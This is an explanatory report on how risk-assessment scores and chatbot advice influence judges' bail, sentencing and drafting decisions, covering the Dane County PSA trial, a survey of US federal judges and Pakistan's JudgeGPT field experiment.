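# How Conversational AI Advice Affects Judges' Decisions

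## What does it mean for advice to shift a judge's decision?

Judges in criminal courts take advice from software in two forms. The older form is the risk score, a number or category that estimates, from recorded facts about a defendant, the chance of a missed court date or a new arrest. American courts have used such tools before trial since the early 1960s, according to DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues in *The Intuitive-Override Model*. Some judges now also consult chatbots, programs built on large language models that answer in ordinary sentences, give reasons and can draft the judge's order. It is hard to establish whether either kind of advice changes a judge's decision, because a judge who follows a recommendation might have decided the same way without it.

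Judges see risk scores most often at sentencing and at the first appearance, the hearing where a judge decides whether an arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes first appearances in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge there chooses between a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit with the court before leaving jail. The judge can also add conditions such as monitoring. The file contains a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The defence attorney sometimes explains how long the defendant has lived in the area and whether he has a job or family there, and the prosecutor sometimes adds details about the arrest or the criminal record.

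States differ on what a judge may weigh. New York's statute focuses on the risk that the defendant will miss court, while Arizona and Iowa have judges also consider the risk of new crime. The Wisconsin Legislature's *Considerations in setting conditions of release* permits conditions other than money for three purposes: bringing the defendant back to court, protecting the community from serious harm, and preventing the intimidation of witnesses. The person's ability to give bail is first on its list of proper considerations.

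Judges do this weighing quickly, often dozens of times in one session. Stemen and Griffin, in *Some Observations*, timed hearings in four Illinois counties before and after the state abolished cash bail in September 2023. Hearings typically lasted 4 to 6 minutes before the change. Afterward the medians were 4 to 7 minutes, although hearings in which the state sought detention had medians of 10 to 30. Under the old system, judges gave no reason for 49% to 88% of their bond decisions, depending on the county. These short hearings can matter for the rest of the case, because studies indicate that detention before trial affects both the chance of a guilty finding and the length of the sentence, according to *Pretrial release judgments* (2022).

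### From a score to a recommendation

Dane County's judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which four states were using statewide by 2019. *How the PSA Works*, published by APPR, the initiative that helps courts adopt the tool, lists its nine factors: age at arrest, whether the current offence is violent, whether another charge was pending, prior misdemeanour convictions, prior felony convictions, prior violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. The PSA does not use race, gender, employment or housing.

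According to Stanford Law School's (2019) factsheet on the PSA, the developers ran logistic regressions on about 750,000 past cases to estimate how much each factor multiplies the odds of an outcome. They then rounded the multipliers to whole-number weights to make scoring easier. Four of the factors feed a missed-court total of 0 to 7 points, and seven feed a new-crime total of 0 to 13. A conversion table turns each total into a score from 1 to 6, and a third total becomes a yes-or-no flag for violence. In the development data, 10% of people with a missed-court score of 1 failed to appear, compared with 40% of those with a 6. For new crime, the rates ranged from 10% to 55%. These rates cover only people who were released at some point before trial, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come to court.

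COMPAS, a commercial product, is less open. The report that a sentencing judge sees has a bar chart of scores from one to ten for pretrial, general and violent recidivism. A Stanford Law School factsheet (2019) describes one version of the pretrial scale, which combines eight items, including drug history, employment status and length of time in the community. The makers of COMPAS fitted the weights on data from 2,831 felony defendants in one Michigan county and disclose the weights only to licensed users and stakeholders. Cut points sort raw totals into tenths and then into low, medium and high, so the score is a rank, and a 7 does not mean a 70% chance of the predicted outcome.

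Local officials turn these numbers into recommendations, meaning explicit suggestions of what to decide. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* tells each jurisdiction to draw up a grid with the missed-court score on one side and the new-arrest score on the other, and to write a presumptive level of supervision in each box. In Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)*, for example, a defendant who scores 3 on both scales falls in Release Level 2, which means checking in with court staff at least twice a month.

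The grid also gives local estimates, which show that a score alone conveys little about risk. In Boone County, people with a new-arrest score of 3 have an estimated 87% chance of staying arrest-free, so about 13% are arrested. In the original development data, 23% of people with that score were arrested.

A recommendation combines a prediction with a policy choice, and a judge can accept one while rejecting the other. In an example from APPR, a person with no record faces a charge of first-degree violence. The person's scores are very low, but many jurisdictions still tell judges to consider stricter supervision. Local policy also determines which options can be recommended. Current grids leave out detention, whereas the older framework that DeMichele and colleagues encountered could recommend it. Dane County's version recommended either a signature bond or cash bail.

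### How a chatbot produces an answer

A large language model writes its answer one word, or part of a word, at a time. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts well which piece comes next. Further training pushes its output towards answers that people rate as helpful. When a judge types a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece, the program adds one of the likelier ones to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. This process does not look up cases. In a system with retrieval, a search program finds passages in a case-law database that match the question and places them beside it, so that the answer can draw on the actual words of a judgment. Without retrieval, the model generates a citation the same way it generates any other text. Because citations follow a rigid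 pattern of party names, volume, reporter, page and year, a model can easily produce one that looks right but refers to no real case. Retrieval makes invented cases rarer, but the search can still miss the controlling case and the model can still misdescribe a real one.

A chatbot's influence is harder to measure than a risk score's because its answer can vary with the wording of the question and from one run to the next, while the same nine PSA entries always yield the same scores. A chatbot also needs no locally agreed grid. If a judge asks whether to release a defendant, it may propose a ruling directly from the facts, with the trade-off between risk and liberty embedded in its prose.

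### Agreement and influence

Influence is the difference between what a judge decides with advice and what she would have decided without it. Agreement doesn't measure this, because she might have made the same decision on her own. Suppose a judge decides 100 bail cases after seeing a recommendation in each, and matches it in 70. Agreement is 70%, and the other 30 decisions are overrides. If she would have matched the recommendation in 66 of the same cases without seeing it, because she gives weight to the same criminal records that went into the score, then the advice moved her in roughly 4 cases, net.

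A net change of 4 can arise in many ways. The judge may have switched to the recommendation in four cases and never away from it. Or she may have switched to it in 12 cases and away from it in 8, so that the advice changed 20 rulings. At the extreme, she switched to it in all 34 cases where she would have disagreed and away from it in 30 where she would have agreed, for a total of 64 changed rulings. A judge can also have good reason to move away from the advice. A printout that lists an old missed hearing may prompt her to ask about it, hear a good excuse, and be more lenient than she would have been without the printout.

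No one can observe the influence of advice in a single case. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses $D(1)$ for the decision with a recommendation and $D(0)$ for the decision without one, and each real case yields only one of the two. Researchers can, however, assign the advice at random and compare averages. In Dane County, court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge the printout only when the case number ended in an even digit.

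In the published counts from that trial, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75.5% when the judge had. Seeing the advice therefore raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, and the rest of the agreement would have occurred without it.

The overall share of cash bail hardly differed, at 25.2% without the printout and 25.6% with it, which conceals differences in both directions when the same counts are split by recommendation. Where the recommendation was cash bail, the judge imposed it in 52% of cases with the printout and 43% without. Where the recommendation was a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail in 11% of cases with the printout and 15% without, a gap small enough to be chance.

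Outside an experiment, the judge's word is often the only evidence of whether advice shifted a decision. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, decided by the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016, the defendant had been rated high risk on all three scales of COMPAS, a risk assessment tool. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment. When Loomis challenged the use of the score, the judge said that it had only corroborated his findings and that he would have imposed the same sentence without it. That may well be true, but he had seen the score before sentencing, so there is no independent record of what he would have done.

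In Cook County before the 2023 reform, when judges cited case-specific factors, they most often cited risk scores and parole or probation status. These citations do little to show that the scores changed decisions, because a judge can cite a score in support of a decision it did not alter.

### Measuring a change of mind

Some experiments get closer by asking for the decision twice, once before the advice and once after. For decisions in numbers, such as months in prison, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

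$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

A judge first considers a sentence of 24 months, sees advice of 36, and imposes 30. The weight she gave the advice is (30 − 24) / (36 − 24) = 6/12 = 0.5, so she moved half the distance toward it. A weight of 0 means she did not move, 1 means she adopted the advice, and a negative value means she moved away from it. The measure works poorly when the advice is close to the judge's initial sentence. If the advice had been 25 months, the same move to 30 would give a weight of 6, and if it had been exactly 24, the weight would be undefined because the denominator would be zero.

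For yes-or-no decisions, the effect of advice should be measured with a switch rate, which is the share of initial disagreements with the advice that end in agreement. In the bail example, the judge's first decision differed from the advice in 34 cases. If she switched to match the advice in 12 of them, her switch rate is 12/34, or 35%. Her 8 switches away from the advice need a separate rate, based on the 66 cases in which her first decision matched it. That rate is 8/66, or 12%.

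When a study reports how often advice changed people's decisions, it matters whether the percentage is of all cases or only of those where the person first disagreed with the advice. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment and judging, cites a laboratory experiment in which participants changed their predictions after algorithmic advice in 7% of cases. A percentage of all cases will be lower than a percentage of disagreements, because people who already agree with the advice have no reason to move towards it.

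Both measures depend on a first judgment made before the advice arrives. Suppose the record shows only that the advice was 36 months and the sentence was 30. If the judge began at 24, she gave the advice a weight of 0.5. If she began at 18, the weight was 0.67, and if she had settled on 30 from the start, it was zero. Court files do not normally record the first judgment, and asking for it may change the final decision, since a judge who has just written down 24 months may feel she has to defend it. Chatbots complicate this further because their advice can arrive in stages while the judge is still deciding, and her opening question may already reveal which way she leans. Random assignment, as in Dane County, avoids the need for a first judgment but gives only net figures.

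### Overreliance, automation bias and anchoring

These measures show how large a shift was, but not whether it was a good one. Researchers and lawyers use several terms to describe that, and they are easy to confuse. The example of one defendant can distinguish most of them. His PSA printout counts a missed hearing and recommends cash bail. But he was in another county's jail on the day of the hearing, and the scoring rules exclude such absences. Without the printout, the judge would have correctly released him on a signature bond.

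If she imposes cash bail because of the printout, that is overreliance, which means following wrong advice when she would have decided correctly alone. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. She would show it here by never checking the jail record in the file. The two often occur together, but automation bias refers to how she handled the evidence, while overreliance refers to the result. If the score had been correct, the same inattention would have done no harm that day.

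Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overriding every recommendation avoids overreliance but is not appropriate reliance, because it also means rejecting correct advice. The judge in the example would have to reject this printout and still accept the next one if it correctly pointed to release against her instinct. Accepting advice that goes against instinct can be uncomfortable. One judge told DeMichele and colleagues that it was "hard to wrap your head around" releasing a person charged with felony burglary, even though data from a million cases indicated little risk.

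Rubber-stamping means formally approving something without examining the reasons for it. A judge who signs a release order drafted by a chatbot without reading its reasoning has rubber-stamped it, even if the order is sound. A judge can also rubber-stamp a draft from a clerk or a prosecutor.

Anchoring is the pull of a first number or view on a later judgment. Unlike all of the effects above, it does not require the judge to trust the source. Suppose a prosecutor asks for $5,000 bail. The judge rejects that figure as absurd but sets bail at $2,000, when she would have set $500 if no one had named a sum.

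Judges are susceptible to anchoring even without software. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several experiments with written hypothetical cases in which jurors and professional judges showed anchoring, and a study of court records that also suggests it. DeMichele and colleagues report that Guthrie and co-authors found trial judges relying on arbitrary reference points in a series of such experiments. Hypothetical cases lack the lawyers, the defendant and the consequences of a real hearing, so they are better evidence that anchoring occurs than of how strong it is in court.

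The decision a judge would have made without AI advice is seldom free of other advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konecni of judges who said they weighed many factors in setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. When a judge receives a risk score or a chatbot's advice, someone in the hearing has usually already proposed a figure. The 1975 finding may partly reflect agreement rather than influence, since a prosecutor who knows the judge can ask for what the judge was already going to order.

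## What do judges ask chatbots to do, and what changes when a court supplies one?

Judges receive risk scores whether or not they ask for them, but a chatbot gives advice only when someone types a question, so its effect on decisions depends first on what judges ask. Researchers get different answers depending on whether they survey judges or read their prompts. In surveys, American federal judges say they use AI mainly for legal research and almost never to decide cases. In Pakistan, researchers could read the prompts, and in about a fifth of them judges asked the chatbot to work out the right outcome, supply the reasoning or write the order.

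### What American judges report

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of American judges. In December 2025, the researchers emailed a five-minute questionnaire to 502 judges chosen at random from the 1,738 active judges of the federal bankruptcy, trial and appeals courts. Of the 112 who replied, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most widely used tool was the AI research function of the legal database Westlaw (38.4%), followed by ChatGPT (28.6%).

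Of the 110 judges who answered the question about purposes, 30.0% said they used AI for legal research, the most common purpose, and 15.5% for reviewing documents. Uses closer to the ruling were rare. Two judges said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases, five to "inform decisions" and two to "make decisions".

Legal research and decision-making overlap more than these categories suggest. One respondent reported using AI only for broad, open-ended questions, to help find the right authority. But if a judge asks which legal test governs a claim, and the test settles the claim, the answer is advice about the outcome, even though the judge would still tick "legal research" on the questionnaire.

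The response rate is a more serious problem. Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, but that covers only chance variation in random sampling, not the possibility that judges who use AI were more or less willing to answer than other judges. The 61.6% corresponds to 69 judges. If none of the 390 judges who didn't respond had ever used AI, the figure for the whole sample would be 14%, and if all of them had, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey has no data on these judges that would narrow the range.

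Some of the answers also conflict. Fifteen judges ticked "I don't use AI in my work" after reporting that they used one of the listed tools, and three of those judges had reported weekly use. Judges were even less certain about their staff's use. Nearly 40% said that others in their chambers used AI for legal research, while several wrote that they did not know what their staff did with it. Law clerks write memos and first drafts, so chatbot advice can reach a judge who has never used a chatbot.

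A third of the judges permit their staff to use AI, a fifth formally prohibit it, and about a quarter have no official policy. According to LawNext, one judge who allows AI still has a firm policy against letting it write the content of orders or opinions.

### How early adopters divide the work

Judges who have used chatbots for longer draw a similar line between using them for support and using them to decide. The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* draws on one-hour interviews with 13 state and federal judges in ten states in October and November 2025. All 13 were early adopters, so their answers illustrate how enthusiasts work but don't show how common any practice is.

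These judges mostly gave AI low-risk jobs such as planning training events and drafting speeches, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. Some also used it to summarize filings, to think of questions for oral argument, or to draft opinions, though only after deciding the case themselves. Several compared the chatbot to a judicial intern and said they asked it only questions whose general answer they already knew.

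A judge who forms her own view before the advice arrives is less likely to change her mind completely and can more easily spot an obvious error. This habit protects her less when her first view is wrong and the chatbot supplies plausible reasons for it.

Several of the interviewed judges avoided AI for legal research because checking the answers took as long as doing the research themselves. In the federal survey, however, research was the most common use. The choice of tool may explain part of the difference. The federal judges used AI built into legal databases more often than general chatbots, and a database tool can link an answer to a real case, which makes checking quicker.

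Some judges now consult AI during hearings. Magistrate Judge Anthony Porcelli in Florida told a conference in March 2026 that he had recently used an AI tool mid-hearing to research a question that had come up, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). A judge doing this has little time to check the answer. Judge Braswell, quoted by Thomson Reuters, uses AI at hearings to put legal language into plain words for people without a lawyer. She has already decided what she wants to say when she uses it this way.

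### A prompt that contains the answer

The wording of a request can determine much of the reply. *Judging AI* (Rodriguez, 2025) gives an unusually detailed example. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas and a co-author of the federal survey, presided over a challenge to a Texas election law with about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of trial transcript. His chambers loaded the record into Merlin, a document-search platform, and used it to find and summarize testimony.

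Rodriguez wrote his findings on the free-speech claims in the traditional way and published them before asking the platform, which was running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to draft an opinion on one of those claims, a challenge to a restriction on paid canvassing in the presence of mail-in ballots. The draft was 12 pages long, of which two or three were relevant. Like Rodriguez, it applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. But he suspected that the model applied this test because the plaintiffs, who argued for it, had filed more briefs than the defendants. If he was right, the agreement was a coincidence, and the same model might have favored whichever party wrote more.

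On his second attempt, he asked only for findings of fact and specified the parties, headings and points to cover. In one instruction, he asked for "factual conclusions showing how Section 7.04 has limited" the plaintiffs' speech and outreach. He was impressed by the result, which listed cancelled candidate forums, reduced canvassing and witnesses who could not say whether a bottle of water counted as compensation.

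That instruction assumed that the law had limited speech, which was one of the questions at trial. Rodriguez acknowledges that he had to build judgments and assumptions into the prompt. This did no harm because he had already ruled. A judge who sent the same prompt before making up her mind would get the evidence for one side, presented as neutral findings. Rodriguez warns that a judge may become anchored to the output or accept it because it fits what she already believed.

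### Errors that reached the docket

In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew orders that contained AI errors. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a securities case after a lawyer pointed out invented quotations and misreported case outcomes. A law-student intern in his chambers had used ChatGPT. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi replaced a temporary restraining order that listed the wrong parties and misquoted the state law at issue. A law clerk in his chambers had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both drafts had gone onto the public docket before the chambers' usual checks. The judges explained themselves in letters to Senator Charles Grassley, who released them that October.

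Judges who answered the federal survey described near misses of the same kind. One judge's law clerk had just researched a question and, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write a memo on it. Ten of the 11 cases the memo cited were fake. Another judge had heard from a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified.

These incidents were discovered because a lawyer or clerk can look up a case and find that it doesn't exist. Suppose a chatbot cites only real cases but gives more weight to one line of them than the judge would have alone. The losing side's lawyers would see an ordinary ruling, which they could appeal, but no sign that software had played a part. Known errors are therefore a poor guide to how often AI advice changes outcomes.

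### Courts that supply the tool

Courts have started to provide AI tools, partly so that judges don't have to rely on free ones online. Judges across the courts and tribunals service of England and Wales now have Microsoft Copilot on their official platform, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026). In 2025, the Michigan Supreme Court adopted Learned Hand, a platform built for judges and their staff.

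Some courts abroad have systems that write parts of a ruling. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court introduced a tool named MARIA in December 2024 to draft case summaries and reports. In the same year, the intermediate court in Shenzhen, China, began using a language model to draft judgments for judges to revise.

The judges most enthusiastic about a tool tend to use it most and may have worked differently all along, so a rollout of this kind doesn't by itself show what the tool changes. Pakistan's judiciary addressed this problem by assigning access at random. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the results of that experiment, the first large field experiment with generative AI among sitting judges.

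### The JudgeGPT trial

Pakistan has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its district courts had about 1.9 million cases pending in 2024. Researchers built a chatbot called JudgeGPT with the country's Federal Judicial Academy, which trains judges. They enrolled 1,559 trial judges, about half of the national total. Before the study, only about a quarter of these judges were familiar with any large language model.

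JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models and draws on a library of 128,292 judicial opinions and 943 statutes. Its retrieval program picks the ten passages whose words best match the judge's question, and the model answers with footnotes that open those passages. The model has hidden instructions to cite only cases from the library.

A keyword search can miss a relevant case that uses different wording. Far more capable models had also appeared by late 2026. A current system would probably make fewer mistakes, and judges might trust it more, so the trial's results may overstate or understate its effects.

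The researchers assigned the judges to three arms. Judges in the largest arm received JudgeGPT and a course on using it in judicial work. The course consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks and covered prompting, summarizing, drafting and checking citations against their sources. Judges in the second arm received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and those in the control arm received only the general course. The arms differ greatly in size because the academy wanted as many judges as possible to have the tool and the training.

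| Arm | Judges | Course began | Logins per judge | Prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT with targeted training | 1,197 | March 2024, September 2024 or February 2025 | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT with general course | 180 | February 2025 | 10 | 25 |
| General course only | 182 | February 2025 | none | none |

The logins and prompts are estimated differences from the control arm, whose judges had no account. Part of the gap between the first two arms could reflect time, since many judges with targeted training had the tool for up to a year longer. But even when compared forty weeks after getting access, judges with targeted training had sent more than 200 prompts on average, and the others fewer than 50. Homework in the targeted course required using AI, which inflates the early numbers, but these judges kept using the tool long after the three-week course ended.

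The trial did not prevent judges in the control arm from using ChatGPT, and at the follow-up survey 55% of them said they used generative AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. Targeted training raised that share by about 13 percentage points. The trial therefore compares judges who had a court-supplied chatbot with a group in which many judges had found their own, so the effect of AI compared with no AI could be larger than any difference the trial found.

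### What the Pakistani judges typed

JudgeGPT ran on its own platform, so the researchers had the prompts and could sort them by the role the judge gave the chatbot. In nearly 60% of prompts, the judge asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already reached a conclusion and wanted help with a task that wouldn't change it, such as simplifying a finished judgment so that the parties could understand it.

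Another fifth were substantive delegation, in which a judge who has not yet reached a conclusion asks the AI to assess the right outcome, supply the reasoning or write the order. One judge asked whether the accused in a smuggling case should get bail, given how his name had entered the case. Another prompt described two brothers' dispute over a business that one said had belonged to their late father, and ended by asking, "what should be the fate of case?"

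A second classification sorts conversations by type of task. Requests for a ruling on specific facts made up 7.8% of the average judge's conversations but less than 1% of the median judge's, so a minority of judges made most of these requests. But the median was above zero, so at least half of the 805 judges in this analysis made such a request at least once. In the American survey, only a handful of respondents said that AI informed or made their decisions.

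The countries, caseloads and questions differ too much for that contrast to measure how far American judges under-report. The Pakistani figures are also inexact. If the automated classifier misread one or two prompts per judge, that could account for many of the judges with a very small share. The course also required home assignments and a final project, so some of the case-like prompts may have been exercises. Even so, the logs are much better evidence than a questionnaire, because they record what judges typed and don't depend on what judges remember or are willing to admit.

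Compared with judges who had access and the general course, those with targeted training used JudgeGPT more for improving text and summarizing documents, and less for open-ended legal questions, which the course had warned are especially likely to produce invented law. They also gave the chatbot more tasks where they had already reached a conclusion. Mehmood and colleagues interpret this as a sign that training helped judges keep control of the decision.

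Chatbot use rose much more than the proportions of different requests shifted. If a fifth of the prompts in both groups were substantive delegation, a judge with targeted training would have sent about 42 such prompts, and a judge with the general course about 5. For the judge with targeted training to delegate no more often than the other, the training would have had to cut that share from 20% to about 2%. Mehmood and colleagues report no fall of that size. The training plausibly made a typical request safer while increasing how often judges asked the chatbot for a decision.

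### More cases closed

Mehmood and colleagues report as the trial's main result that a district where 20% of judges (the median share) had received JudgeGPT and targeted training resolved 1,848 more cases a year than a district where none had. That is 6.3% of the average district's total of about 29,200.

This estimate is based on the 487 judges who started in March 2024, because the second and third arms began only in February 2025 and the latest available court statistics were for 2024. Pakistan publishes those statistics by district and year, so the researchers calculated these judges' share of the bench in each of 118 districts and tested whether districts with a higher share closed more cases in 2024 than expected from their own history. Because the estimate doesn't compare the three arms, it can't separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of the course.

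The evidence for this estimate is also weaker than the random assignment of judges suggests. A district's share depends partly on chance and partly on how many of its judges volunteered, and districts with many volunteers may have been improving anyway. The researchers found no significant differences between high-share and low-share districts before the trial, and the estimate stays positive when they leave out any one region. But in 2024 the number of cases closed nationally rose by half, from 3.3 million to 5.0 million, far more than a few hundred judges with a chatbot could account for. The analysis counts cases rather than percentage growth, so a national increase that added the most cases in large districts could look like an effect of training if those districts also had more trainees. The researchers control for the number of judges, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

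The size of the effect is hard to reconcile with how little judges used the tool. The average district has about 20 judges, so 20% is four. If those four produced all 1,848 additional cases, each closed about 460 more, an increase of roughly a third on the 115 or so that a participating judge decides in a month. Over the same nine months, a trained judge typically sent a little over 200 prompts, which is about two additional cases per prompt. This is possible, because a judge can reuse a well-made template many times, but it is a lot to attribute to five prompts a week.

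The paper also reports, without explanation, a mean of 1.68 and a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges, although a share cannot exceed 1. The mistake may be only in the summary statistics table, but if it is in the variable itself, a few extreme districts could account for the result. Until Mehmood and colleagues clear this up, the direction of the effect is more believable than the 6.3% figure. Their estimate that each dollar spent on JudgeGPT saves $38.50 depends on that figure, so it is uncertain too.

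The researchers looked for signs that the faster work was rushed. Trained judges reported no detectable change in working hours or workload. Appeals averaged about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases and fell by less than 0.2 per 1,000 at median exposure. That decline is statistically fragile, so it is safer to conclude only that appeals did not visibly rise.

The appeal rate is a loose measure of quality, because litigants appeal when they can afford to and think they might win, and many wrong decisions go unchallenged. These statistics also cover only internal appeals, which other district court judges hear. The rate at which the High Courts overturn the trained judges' decisions would be more informative, but those cases may take several years to finish.

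### Changes in the opinions

Opinions show individual judges' work more closely. Pakistan does not systematically digitize lower-court judgments, so the judges submitted about 4,000 of their own through the course. They may have picked ones they were proud of. The main writing comparisons cover at most 259 judges.

A detection program classified 15% of the text in the control judges' opinions as AI-written, another sign that these judges were using their own chatbots. The share was about 8.5 percentage points higher among judges who used JudgeGPT with targeted training. It was 28 points higher among those who used it with the general course, but that estimate is very imprecise. A stricter test of the two effects together can't rule out that both are zero, although judges with a drafting tool probably did use it to draft.

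The length and readability of opinions did not detectably change. The researchers assessed quality by having a language model, GPT-5 mini, compare pairs of opinions by the same judge, one from before the experiment and one from after. The model rated the later opinion better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for judges in the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers checked 90 pairs without knowing which opinion came first. They agreed with the model 71% of the time and with each other 73% of the time; chance agreement would be 50%.

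That is respectable agreement for a subjective task. The difference between the arms is again too uncertain to pass the stricter test. A language model grading text that another has polished may also give it higher marks for its style, and an overall agreement rate does not show whether the grader's mistakes tend to go in that direction. Mehmood and colleagues warn in their ethics appendix that access without targeted training may lower the quality of opinions, but their estimate for that arm is positive and too noisy to support a conclusion either way.

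The researchers also scored the language of each opinion from 0 to 3 for hostility to women and for favouring Islam. JudgeGPT had no detectable effect on either score. With targeted training, the estimated change in gender bias was 0.009 points, against a control average of 0.26. The margin of error is about 0.15 points in each direction, so the data are compatible with a rise or fall of more than half the control average. The scores also measure only wording, so an opinion that wrongly denies a woman's claim in courteous language could still show no gender bias.

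### Whether the rulings changed

These measures don't capture how much the chatbot influenced decisions. Districts can close more cases, with better prose and no increase in appeals, whether the chatbot changed many rulings or none.

Because judges were randomly assigned, the researchers could have tested directly for net changes, as in Dane County, by comparing how often judges in each arm granted bail, convicted, or found for the plaintiff. Mehmood and colleagues report no such comparison. It would require records of individual cases, which the official statistics lack, or a more complete set of opinions than the judges chose to submit. The researchers also do not match judges' prompts to their rulings. Pakistan's Supreme Court requires judges who use JudgeGPT to check its references and make the decision themselves, but the trial did not track whether they did. The published results do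 not show whether the answer given to the judge who asked about bail in the smuggling case was right, or whether the ruling followed it.

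## How much have risk scores changed judges' decisions?

Risk scores have changed judges' decisions modestly. In the first randomized trial, the judge's decisions moved toward the scores, by 13 percentage points in one high-risk group, but new arrests, missed court dates and days in jail hardly differed. Non-randomized studies that compare courts with and without a tool suggest a larger effect, but it is harder to tell whether the scores caused it.

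### One commissioner and 1,891 cases

Dane County ran its trial from mid-2017 until the end of 2019. The analyses by Imai and colleagues and by Ben-Michael and colleagues cover the first 12 months and count only each person's first arrest, which leaves 1,891 cases. Commissioners, who are junior judicial officers, hold the county's first appearances. One commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the "overwhelming majority" of the cases, according to the interim report by Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*. (The DMF is the county's recommendation grid.) A session covered 20 to 40 defendants, with 3 to 7 minutes for each.

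Hanson could not easily overlook the printout. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer also received copies, and he often asked them to explain why their proposals differed from it. If nobody else mentioned it, a court employee usually did. He looked first at the missed-court score and the past absences behind it, then at whether the person had another case pending, and then at the new-crime score. He paid less attention to the recommendation because he doubted that the grid was based on evidence. So when his decisions moved toward the recommendation, the main cause may have been the scores and the criminal record on the printout.

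The printout raised Hanson's rate of agreement with the recommendation by 5.6 percentage points, a net reduction of a little under a fifth in disagreements.

The results for all 30 months show a clearer shift at the high end of the scale. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that 45% of people with a new-crime score of 5 out of 6 received a signature bond with the printout, compared with 58% without it. Most of the difference was in cash bail of $500 or less, which rose from 19% to 30%. The share given higher bail hardly changed. In the interim data, the printout also made bail decisions more uniform, and this effect was stronger than the shift toward the recommendations.

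These changes had no visible effect on outcomes. During the pretrial period, defendants were arrested or cited again in 28% of the cases with a printout and 27% of those without one, a difference that could be due to chance. Missed court dates, new violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either. Days in jail may have stayed the same because many defendants can pay a few hundred dollars, though the published summary does not test this.

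Danser and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. The scores may have predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high missed-court scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low ones. Bail itself may also have little effect on behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would get into trouble on a signature bond but not on cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same way on either.

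If the 5% estimate is right, rearrest rates are a poor test of whether a score influenced the judge. Suppose a score leads judges to require cash bail instead of a signature bond for 13 more people in every 100, and cash bail deters one in 20 of those 13 from reoffending. That would prevent fewer than one new arrest per 100 people, so a study that measured only arrests would probably miss the score's effect on judges' decisions.

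Hanson was convinced that the printout had improved his decisions. In December 2019 the researchers asked him what he would think if it turned out to have no effect on missed court dates, new crime or jail time. "I'd be astonished," he said. A judge's confidence in a tool is weak evidence that it works.

### Did the printout reduce mistakes?

A score could improve decisions without changing the arrest rate much, for example by sparing people unnecessary cash bail. To test this, Ben-Michael and colleagues judge each decision by what the defendant would have done on a signature bond. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then gets into trouble, for example by being arrested again. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

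Researchers can count the false negatives but not the false positives, because they never see how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Random assignment gets around it when the aim is only to compare the two groups. Since the case number determined who had a printout, the share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. Each of these people receives either a signature bond, which is a correct decision that researchers can see, or cash bail, which is a false positive that they can't. If the correct signature bonds rise by one point, the false positives must therefore fall by one point:

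$$\text{FP}_{\text{with}} - \text{FP}_{\text{without}} = \text{TN}_{\text{without}} - \text{TN}_{\text{with}}$$

Here FP is the share of all cases that are false positives, and TN ("true negatives") is the share that are correct signature bonds.

Imai and colleagues published counts for new arrests. Without the risk-score printout, 211 of 943 cases (22.4%) had a signature bond and a new arrest, and 494 (52.4%) had a signature bond and no new arrest. With the printout, the figures were 202 of 948 (21.3%) and 503 (53.1%). False negatives fell by 1.1 percentage points and false positives by 0.7, so total mistakes fell by just under 2 points.

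That difference could easily be chance, because a simple comparison of two groups this size has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues use slightly updated data and adjust for defendants' records, and they also find no significant change in mistakes, whether the outcome is a new arrest, a new violent arrest or a missed court date. They describe their estimates as relatively precise. The data rule out a dramatic improvement, but not a benefit or harm of a few points.

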